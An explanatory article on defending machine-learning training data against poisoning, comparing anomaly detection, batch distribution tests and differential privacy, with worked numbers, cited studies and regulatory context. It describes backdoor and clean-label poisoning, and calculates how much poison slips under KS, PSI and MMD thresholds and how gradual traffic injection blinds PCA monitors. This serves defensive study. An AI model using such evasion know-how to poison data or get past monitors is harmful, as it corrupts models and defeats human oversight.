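# Detecting poisoned training data with statistical baselines and distribution-shift tests, compared with differential privacy

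## Data poisoning, statistical baselines and membership inference

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can add to or alter those examples can influence a model without touching its code. A spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and a language model learns from text that its developer has gathered, much of it from the web. Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

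In one family of defences against poisoning, the defender records the statistical properties of normal training data, then searches new data for records or batches that depart from them. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. It was originally designed to protect the people whose records are in the data.

### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want to make a model useless. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed how to do this to a spam filter by writing spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam, and then blocks so much real mail that users have reason to switch it off.

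Other attackers want to change the model's answers on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the service began to misclassify that family.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with an attack on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and assigned it to any later image with the patch. The trigger can also be a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that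 Wenger and colleagues used to attack face recognition. A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the input that will trigger the behaviour.

Researchers classify these aims slightly differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also places them among targeted attacks, which it separates from indiscriminate ones. For a defender, it is more useful to distinguish damage that ordinary testing reveals from damage that it misses. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attack on overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. A backdoored classifier, however, can score as well as a clean one on test images without the trigger, so its owner has to find the problem in the training data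 or inside the model.

The poisoning fraction, *p*, is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. If an attacker adds *m* records to *n* clean ones, *p* = *m*/(*n* + *m*), so adding 50 poisoned messages to 950 clean ones gives *p* = 5%. Crude attacks on overall performance, such as flipping labels at random, may need a large *p*, while an attack on a handful of inputs can succeed with a much smaller one.

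Attackers can gain control of some training data for little money. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet issued jointly with partner agencies, cites 2023 research on datasets collected from the web. Some of these datasets are lists of links, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what its links deliver. Enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and in one case $60. The same research estimated that edits made just before Wikipedia's regular snapshots could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

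Attackers can often supply training examples but not control their labels. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. In malware classification, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with altered labels, but they evade the most obvious check on a dataset, which is to look for wrong labels.

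### Odd records and changed batches

A baseline is a statistical description of data assumed to be normal. Defenders compare new data against it. It can be as simple as an average or as complex as a model of how hundreds of measurements vary together. Defenders often build it from a trusted reference set, a small collection of examples that someone has verified as clean.

Anomaly detection scores individual records by how far they depart from a baseline. Suppose a mail provider has verified 1,000 messages and found that their average length is 200 words, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 50. A new message of 500 words is six standard deviations above the average, and very few normal messages would be that long. Real detectors apply the same idea to many measurements at once. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes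 methods that use a distance between records from methods that score a record by its gradient, the direction and strength with which it would push the model's parameters during training.

The provider can also ask whether a whole batch has changed. Suppose 1,000 new messages arrive with an average length of 210 words and the same spread. A message of 210 words is entirely unremarkable, only a fifth of a standard deviation above the old average, so anomaly detection would have little to flag. A two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, gives a different result. The simplest version divides the gap between the two averages by the gap that chance would typically produce:

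10 / (50 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 4.5

If both sets came from the same source, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The provider can be confident that something about the mail has changed, but it cannot identify which messages are responsible. The two-sample test can fail just as easily. One 500-word message in an otherwise normal batch raises the batch average by 0.3 words, too little for the test to distinguish from noise, but anomaly detection finds the message immediately.

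Neither method reveals why the data changed. Distribution shift, or drift, is any change in the statistical properties of data, innocent or malicious. The NSA and its partners give the example of a data supplier that switches a field from miles to kilometres. This change would set off almost any test, though it isn't an attack. A baseline also can't reveal changes in properties it doesn't record. For example, a provider that records only message length would miss an attacker who plants a trigger phrase in messages of ordinary length.

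### Thresholds and the two error rates

To turn an anomaly score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold and flag every record that scores above it. Two rates measure how well the resulting test works. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean records that it flags.

In this invented example, a dataset has 100,000 records and an attacker controls 100 of them, so *p* = 0.1%. The scores of clean records follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of poisoned records follow a curve of the same shape centred on 3.

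| Flag scores above | False positive rate | True positive rate | Clean records flagged | Poisoned records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | about 2,270 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | about 135 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% | about 3 | 16 |

At the lowest threshold, the defender removes most of the poisoned records but also discards about 27 clean records for every poisoned one. At the highest threshold, nearly every flag is correct, but 84 poisoned records stay in the training set. The better setting depends on how harmful it is to lose a clean record and whether 84 poisoned records are enough for the attack to work. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the usual way to compare detectors, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

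Because poisoned records are rare in this example, even a 2.3% false positive rate overwhelms the defender with false alarms. The problem is acute in network security. Vassilev and colleagues note that detectors there must raise very few false alarms and also miss very few intrusions, since a single miss can be serious.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the defender needs a score that separates clean from poisoned records more sharply, while the attacker tries to make them harder to tell apart. If the attacker makes the poisoned records less unusual, so that their scores centre on 1, a threshold of 2 catches 16 of them instead of 84, with the same number of false alarms. Data sanitization, the removal of suspect records before training, is vulnerable to this because it depends on poisoned records being different from normal ones. Vassilev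 and colleagues report that sanitization against backdoors works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. An attacker may have to make the attack less effective to keep it hidden, but how much less varies from case to case.

### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference is an attack used to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease and lets outsiders query it. An insurer that already holds a customer's age and test results could learn the diagnosis by establishing that the customer's record was in the training set. This can happen even if the hospital never releases the record and the model gives only sensible answers.

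The attack is possible because models tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than other examples. In a simple version by Yeom and colleagues, the attacker measures the model's loss on a record, which is how wrong its prediction is, and concludes that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. More refined attacks resemble the baselines described above. In the LiRA attack, Carlini and colleagues train their own models, some with the record and some without it, to learn what outputs to expect in each case, then use a statistical test to see which case the target model fits better. Researchers judge these attacks by the same error rates as a poisoning detector. Here, the true positive rate is the share of members the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly identified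 as members.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure. Call the procedure *M*. It must involve some randomness, so that running it twice on the same data can produce different models. Let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that are identical except that one of them has one extra record, and let *S* be any set of possible outcomes. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such choice,

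Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. For the hospital, this means that training was almost as likely to produce the same model without the customer's record. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. An ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, and an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7. The δ term allows for outcomes that exceed this factor, and practitioners keep it tiny. Some researchers instead compare datasets in which one record replaces another, which somewhat changes the meaning of ε.

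Calling a model "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε. The release of the 2020 US census used ε = 19.61, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million. Vassilev and colleagues explain that organisations often choose large values because the theoretical analysis often assumes the worst case and strict settings reduce accuracy. They recommend running privacy attacks on the trained model to measure how much it leaks. Engineers most often train differentially private models with DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

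### Two threats with two different defences

Poisoning attacks the integrity of a model, and membership inference attacks the confidentiality of its data. A poisoner writes to the training set before or during training. Someone attempting membership inference usually only needs to query the finished model. (Vassilev and colleagues use narrower terms: they reserve "integrity" for targeted and backdoor attacks, file general degradation under "availability", and prefer "privacy" to "confidentiality".)

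Success against one threat is therefore no evidence of success against the other. A hospital could verify every record in its training set by hand, end up with *p* = 0, and still publish a model that reveals who its patients were. Differential privacy does not inspect the records, so it cannot identify which ones an attacker wrote. But it does limit the influence of each record, including poisoned ones, which is why Ma and colleagues have proposed it as a defence against poisoning.

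The joint information sheet of May 2025 also treats the two threats separately. The NSA wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend anomaly detection before training to find and remove suspicious data points that may be due to poisoning. They also recommend sanitizing the data by filtering, sampling and normalization before every training or fine-tuning run. To detect drift, they advise comparing the distributions of the training and test data, and they offer a rule of thumb for distinguishing drift from an attack by how abruptly the change occurs.

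The sheet lists differential privacy elsewhere, among techniques for protecting sensitive data. There the NSA and its partners mention membership inference and warn that protecting against it sacrifices some accuracy. Their advice is general, with no threshold or target error rate, and they concede that filtering malicious data out of the largest web datasets is "a best-effort endeavor".

European law also leaves the choice of methods open. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that try to manipulate the training data set. The provision explicitly lists data poisoning and confidentiality attacks among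 the threats. It mentions neither anomaly detection nor differential privacy, so developers have to choose their own techniques and justify them as fitting the risks.

As of October 2026 these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review reported that this amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August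 2030 in any case.

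## Checking each new batch of data against a recorded profile

Many companies retrain their models on fresh data every day or every hour. Nobody reads the new records first, so a fault or an attack in the data feed can reach the model within one training run. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a Google system that checks each incoming batch automatically. Hundreds of Google's product teams used it to monitor several petabytes of data per day. One difficulty was that training pipelines tend to keep running when the data look wrong, so text in place of a number, which would often crash an ordinary program, may instead produce a worse model.

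Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter every night on 10,000 newly labelled messages. For each message it stores the length in words, the sender's country and the label. The pipeline first compares the batch with a schema, which lists the columns the batch should contain and the values each may take. Length must be a whole number above zero, country must be a known code, and the label must be "spam" or "legitimate". A batch with no country column fails. But engineers usually keep such rules loose to avoid false alarms, so a batch in which every message had exactly 200 words would pass.

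The pipeline then builds a profile of the batch by recording each column's share of missing values, its average and spread, and how often each value occurs. The baseline is the profile of the previous batch or of a trusted reference set.

To compare two profiles, the pipeline needs a measure of distance. For columns with categories, the open-source version of Google's system, TensorFlow Data Validation, offers the largest change in any one value's share:

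*d* = max over *i* of |*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of value *i* in the baseline and *q*ᵢ is its share in the new batch. If messages from Germany fall from 30% of the mail to 22%, and no other country's share moves by more, *d* is 0.08. If the engineers have set a limit of 0.05, the system raises an alert. Someone then either repairs the feed or decides the change is real and accepts the batch.

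Engineers can easily understand a limit like this, but so can an attacker. Suppose the attacker controls a share *p* of the batch and the rest of the mail looks as it did before. If value *i* makes up a share *g*ᵢ of the poisoned records, its share in the whole batch is

*q*ᵢ = (1 − *p*) *r*ᵢ + *p* *g*ᵢ

so the change is *p* × |*g*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ|, which can never be larger than *p*. With a limit of 0.05, an attacker can insert up to 500 messages into a batch of 10,000 and, whatever countries they claim to come from, the poison alone will not set off the alert.

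### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

A statistical test sets its limit according to the number of records, so the limit tightens as data accumulate. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature. For every value *z*, the pipeline computes the share of baseline records at or below *z*, *F*_ref(*z*), and the same share in the new batch, *F*_new(*z*). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

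*D* = max over *z* of |*F*_ref(*z*) − *F*_new(*z*)|

With *n* records on each side and a false positive rate of α, the pipeline flags the batch if *D* exceeds a critical value of approximately

*D*_crit = √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(2/*n*)

At α = 5% the first factor is 1.36. In the earlier example, the average message length rose from 200 words to 210, with a standard deviation of 50. The two distributions are furthest apart at 205 words, where 54% of the old messages are shorter but only 46% of the new ones are. *D* is therefore about 0.08. With 1,000 messages on each side the critical value is 0.061, so the test would usually flag the change. Unlike a comparison of averages, the test can also detect a change in spread or shape that leaves the average the same.

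Real datasets have many features, and testing each at 5% would produce frequent false alarms. With 100 independent features, a clean batch would fail at least one test 99.4% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of features, so each of the 100 tests runs at 0.05% and the chance of any false alarm in the batch stays at or below 5%. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a widely used comparison of shift detectors, uses this correction because it is valid however the features depend on one another. The paper describes the correction as conservative, meaning that it makes real changes harder to detect.

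Poisoned records that make up a share *p* of the batch can move the cumulative distribution of any feature by at most *p*, the same limit that applies to a profile. With 10,000 records on each side, the critical value is about 0.019. Poisoning 1% of the batch can shift the distribution by at most 0.01, so the batch fails only if random variation adds the rest of the difference. To lower the critical value to 0.01, the provider needs about 37,000 records on each side, or about 83,000 if it tests 100 features with the Bonferroni correction.

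Even these numbers hold only if the attacker is careless and puts every poisoned record at one extreme of the feature. If the attacker chooses less conspicuous values that move the distribution by only 0.005, the provider needs about 148,000 records in each sample to lower the critical value for a single feature to 0.005.

The table below gives the critical value for different batch sizes and the number of poisoned records a batch could contain with its test statistic still below that value, even if the records were placed where they are easiest to detect.

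| Records on each side | Critical value, one feature | Poisoned records below it | Critical value, 100 features | Poisoned records below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | about 60 | 0.091 | about 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | about 190 | 0.029 | about 290 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | about 610 | 0.0091 | about 910 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | about 1,900 | 0.0029 | about 2,900 |

As batches grow, poisoned records must make up a smaller share of the batch to go undetected, but that smaller share amounts to more records. Larger batches therefore make the test stronger against an attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the training set, but weaker against one who needs a fixed number of records, such as the few hundred documents that can be enough in language-model pretraining.

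Very large batches also make the test too sensitive. With a million records on each side, it flags any change of more than about 0.2 percentage points, and ordinary data change by that much all the time. Rabanser and colleagues' tests flagged a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although researchers generally treat the two sets as coming from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which did not harm the classifier, but a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ (the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets had the same source).

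### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a popular alternative that comes from credit scoring. The analyst divides a feature into bins, often ten bins that each hold 10% of the baseline, and adds up a term for each one:

PSI = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the feature is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. These thresholds do not depend on the number of records.

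The PSI limits are also loose enough to miss a lot of poison. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of a batch and puts every poisoned record in one of ten equal bins. That bin grows from 10% to 10.9% of the data, and the other nine shrink to 9.9% each. The PSI is about 0.0009, less than a hundredth of the lower limit of 0.1. To reach that limit, the attacker would need to control about 12.5% of the batch. Collecting ten million more records wouldn't change this. The index also misses any movement within a bin.

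In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested drift detectors on data from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, where most of them work. They explain that measures of one feature at a time, including the PSI, dominate industrial monitoring because they take little computation and are easy to report. All such measures miss changes in how features occur together.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

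Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete records instead of single columns. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. Rabanser and colleagues used

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / σ)

This equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ, which controls how quickly the similarity fades, to the median distance between records. The statistic combines three averages:

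MMD² = (average *k* within the baseline) + (average *k* within the new batch) − 2 × (average *k* between the two)

If both sets come from the same source, a record resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and the sum is close to zero.

Analysts usually find the critical value with a permutation test. The analyst pools all the records, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD² again. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how large MMD² gets by chance. If the original MMD² is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, the analyst flags the batch.

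MMD can detect a change in how features are related even when each feature's own distribution stays the same. Suppose that in the baseline, half of all messages have an attachment, half come from a new sender, and the two features are independent, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the mail. In the new batch, every message from a new sender has an attachment and no other message does. Both features still have a share of 50%, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the PSI are zero for each. MMD² is about 0.10 if "yes" counts as 1, "no" counts as 0, and σ is 1.

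The statistic is weak against small amounts of poison because MMD² is proportional to *p*². At *p* = 1%, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of its value for a fully poisoned batch. The statistic also loses power as the number of features grows, and it doesn't show which features have changed.

Computing time is another obstacle. The exact version compares every record with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 new records at a time. At Trendyol, it took Pullu and colleagues a median of 36 seconds per batch, even on samples of 3,000 rows. They had more success with random Fourier features, an approximation that turns each record into a few hundred numbers and compares their averages. On a cluster of machines, this version processed a batch of about 2.75 million rows in under three seconds.

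### Measured detection rates

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often such tests work. They altered the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, in ten ways. Some alterations added noise, some rotated, shifted or zoomed the images, and some removed images of one class. They varied how strong the change was, what share of the images it affected (10%, 50% or all) and how many images the detector received.

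An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so they first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers. The best method overall used a classifier already trained for another purpose. The classifier gives each image ten probabilities, one for each class, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction compares those probabilities across the two sets. To the researchers' surprise, separate tests on each number did about as well as MMD. The table gives the share of changes that the best method detected at the 5% significance level.

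| Images affected | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The kind of change mattered as much as the number of images. The method detected the change every time, with as few as 20 images, when the new set contained only images of zeros (or only the first class of CIFAR-10) and some were also rotated or shifted. It detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect. The method caught it in 40% of trials with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000.

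The first row of the table matters most for poisoning, and even 10% is a large share for an attacker to control. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods which look for individual outliers may suit this case better. They also say they did not design their approach to defend against worst-case attacks. Reducing an image to ten numbers discards most of its content, so an attacker who knows the method can look for changes that don't affect those numbers.

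Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this study and obtained similar detection rates, which differed by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. They then tried the tests on a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows, which they split into 50 batches and compared with 100,000 reference rows. They gave every row an artificial yes-or-no label, and partway through the table they changed the labeling rule for some of the rows.

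In the strong version of this experiment, the new rule changed between 5% and 10% of all labels. The changes were concentrated in the later batches, and by the researchers' formula, about a quarter of the labels in a fully affected batch changed. The fast version of MMD flagged 80.4% of affected batches and 3.2% of unaffected ones. The weak version is much closer to what a careful poisoner would do. In that version, the rule changed 0.29% to 0.57% of all labels, and about 1.4% of those in a fully affected batch. The same test flagged none of the affected batches. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers ran each scenario only once and chose the threshold partly from batches that they later used to measure false positives.

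The experiment also produced false alarms. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged every batch, whether or not its labels had changed. Two columns held identification numbers, and because the researchers took the first rows of each batch instead of a random sample, these numbers always differed from those in the reference rows. This difference produced a gap of about 0.20, which hid the gap of 0.06 from the label change. Removing the identifier columns or sampling both sides in the same way might have prevented this, but the researchers did not test either remedy. All the tests also flagged one batch for a harmless reason, which the researchers traced to daily traffic patterns.

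A shift that affects a whole batch can be detected even when the batch is small. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 photographs with the original collection. Detection generally improved with larger groups, but the best method was reliable with only 16 photographs. Scoring photographs individually worked much worse. When set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar photographs, the six scoring methods also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

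Results like these are weak evidence of how well a test detects rare poison, because every photograph in the new groups came from the other collection. *LatentDiff* (2026), which presents a method for finding differences between large image collections, likewise criticizes existing shift-detection benchmarks for assuming that differences are widespread and so leaving out cases in which only a small fraction of the samples differ.

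### Poison that changes only combinations of features

An attacker can also exploit the weakness of single-feature profiles. In November 2025, Mohus, Li and Yang of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology described such an attack in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. It makes two features occur together more or less often without changing how common either one is.

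Take two yes-or-no features. The attacker replaces some records that have only the first feature with records that have both, and the same number of records that have only the second with records that have neither. If each replacement affects a share *x* of the dataset, the four combinations change as follows:

| | Second feature absent | Second feature present |
|---|---|---|
| First feature absent | + *x* | − *x* |
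| First feature present | − *x* | + *x* |

Every row and column adds up to zero, so the distribution of each feature is unchanged. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or PSI on either feature alone therefore has nothing to detect, however many records there are.

The researchers tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for facial attributes. In their most extreme example, they removed every image labelled as a man without high cheekbones, while keeping the overall shares of men and of people with high cheekbones the same. This required replacing 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%.

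They then trained image generators on clean and poisoned data, ten of each for every setting, and measured the correlation between the chosen features in the generated pictures. In one type of generator, the correlation between being male and having high cheekbones went from −0.14 to 0.44, and the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.13 to 0.48. A second type of generator learned the false associations less strongly, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20. On a collection of food photographs, one pair of ingredients went from having no correlation to a correlation of 0.28, but the correlation for another pair barely changed, from −0.14 to −0.12. In all these experiments, the clean and poisoned generators showed no statistically significant difference in how often each feature appeared.

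The attack was easier to detect in other ways. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes the poisoned models' images as nearly identical in quality to those of clean models, based on a standard score of how closely generated images resemble real ones. However, its significance tests show that, for the first type of generator, the poisoned models scored worse on both pairs of facial features. A defender could notice this only by training a clean model for comparison. The attacker must also control a large share of the training data. When the researchers varied that share in steps of five percentage points, the effect on the generated images became statistically significant only above 10%.

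A profile that records how common each pair of features is, rather than each feature alone, could detect the change. For *N* records and *M* features, this takes computing time proportional to *N* × *M*² and storage proportional to *M*². Mohus, Li and Yang consider such a detector infeasible in practice, but that seems too pessimistic for data of this kind. CelebA has 40 labelled attributes and therefore 780 pairs. Counting all of them in 121,599 images takes about 95 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

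Such a profile would be fairly sensitive too. Suppose the defender has a clean reference set of the same size, and a pair of features occurs together in a quarter of the images. With a Bonferroni correction for 780 pairs, a change has to exceed about four standard errors:

4 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 121,599) ≈ 0.007

A change of 0.7 percentage points in how often the two features occur together would therefore reach the threshold. In the CelebA example, the attackers changed this figure by 29 percentage points.

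Deciding which features to count is harder, since an attacker can choose a property that nobody has labelled, such as background colour. Attackers could also leave the counts for every pair of features unchanged and alter only combinations of three. 1,000 features form about 500,000 pairs but about 166 million triples. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids listing the combinations, but it works only on features that the defender has measured, and it becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows.

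A defender also needs a clean baseline. Without one, the defender can only search for unusually strong associations, as *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* proposes. The paper acknowledges that innocent associations can be stronger than planted ones and suggests having an expert review the most suspicious pairs.

### What batch tests catch reliably

Batch tests work best on broken feeds. If a supplier starts measuring message length in characters instead of words, nearly every value increases several-fold and *D* comes close to its maximum of 1. A few dozen records are enough to detect this. The schema check finds missing columns and impossible values without a statistical test.

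These tests also catch the insertion of many copies of the same record. Suppose an attacker's identical messages make up 1,000 of the 10,000 records in a batch. The copies all have the same length, so the cumulative distribution of lengths jumps at that length. Whatever the length is, the jump creates a gap of at least half the copies' share of the batch, or 0.05. This is well above the critical value of 0.019, and also above the 0.029 that applies when the provider tests 100 features. To avoid detection, the attacker has to vary the copies until they resemble ordinary mail, or spread them over many batches.

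After an alert, someone still has to find the records that caused it. Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second classifier to distinguish the new batch from the baseline, then examining the records it most confidently assigns to the new batch. If a person labels those records correctly, the provider can check whether its existing model gets them wrong. This separates harmful changes from harmless ones, such as the slanted sixes, and requires far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. If the batch contains inserted copies, the records assigned most confidently would probably be those copies.

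A provider can easily detect a change in label proportions if it tests the labels directly. If spam normally makes up 40% of the mail and an attacker relabels 200 legitimate messages in a batch of 10,000 as spam, the share rises to 42%. If the recorded profile also covers 10,000 messages, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 4 of every 1,000 comparisons. But if the attacker relabels 100 legitimate messages as spam and 100 spam messages as legitimate, the share stays at 40%. The provider would then have to examine the labels together with the content of the messages, and the Trendyol results suggest that a batch test could easily miss a change to only 2% of the labels.

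## Gradual poisoning of a baseline that keeps being updated

Normal behaviour changes over time, so many monitoring systems regularly rebuild their baseline from recent data. An attacker who can influence that data can gradually change what the system accepts as normal. In the cases below, the attacker poisons the anomaly detector itself so that it misses a later attack.

### Network traffic

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that looks for unusual traffic in a backbone network, which carries data between regional hubs. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had measured how well the attack worked on data from Abilene, a network with 12 hubs. The data gave the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

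Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together, partly because the same stream of data crosses several links. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes these shared movements. Each measurement is a point in a space with 54 dimensions, one per link. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Four directions are enough to describe most normal traffic. The detector subtracts that normal part from each new measurement *y*:

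*r* = (*y* − *μ*) − Σₖ [*v*ₖ · (*y* − *μ*)] *v*ₖ

Here *μ* is the average measurement and *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the four directions. The detector raises an alarm if the remainder *r* is too long. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, increases the volume on a few links without the usual changes on other links, so *r* is long.

PCA is vulnerable because it chooses its directions by variance, which squares every deviation and so gives large swings a lot of weight. If an attacker sends widely varying amounts of extra traffic along one route while the detector is collecting training data, one of the four directions turns towards that route. A later flood on the same route then looks much more like normal traffic. An operator would notice only that the route had become somewhat busier and more variable.

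The attacker in these experiments controlled a single hub. The table shows how often the detector then missed a denial-of-service attack.

| Extra traffic on the poisoned route | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 4% on average, for one week | about 8% |
| 10% on average, for one week | 24% |
| Rising by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

The gradual version did the most damage, although traffic never rose more than 5% from one week to the next. Each retraining made the previous increase part of the baseline. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that using more than four directions did not protect the detector.

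*Antidote* replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. For example, the readings 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 104 have a standard deviation of 2.4 and a median absolute deviation of 2. If an attacker raises the last reading to 160, the standard deviation rises to 21, but the median absolute deviation is still 2. A version of PCA that finds directions with a large median absolute deviation is therefore mostly unaffected by occasional bursts. *Antidote* also changes how the detector sets its alarm threshold, because poisoned training data could otherwise raise the threshold even if the directions stayed the same.

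Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning had little effect on the robust model. However, any method based on medians can fail once the attacker alters more than half of the readings, and even small additions to most readings can shift the median. Such methods also tend to ignore rare but legitimate patterns. A backup that runs for an hour each week may never influence the baseline, so it could set off an alarm every time.

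### Industrial control systems

Factories, power stations and waterworks use similar detectors to monitor their sensors and pumps. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (August 2026) compared 11 of them in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. They trained each detector on normal readings, then repeated the training after either adding recorded attacks labelled as normal or adding noise to some normal readings. The added or altered readings equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training set, so added attacks made up at most about 9.1% of the enlarged set.

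They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

The table shows nine of the detectors. The last column gives the largest fall in F1 under any type and level of contamination.

| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
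|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.87 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.648 |
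| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after keeping 90% of the variance | 0.81 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 42% | 0.000 |

Performance fell most for the detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours. Adding randomly chosen attack readings equal to only 1% of the training set reduced the F1 score of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to 0.34, because a few attack readings in the training set give later attacks close neighbours. The effect may have been exaggerated because Ozbek and colleagues assigned individual readings to the training and test sets at random, so readings taken moments apart in the same attack could end up in both.

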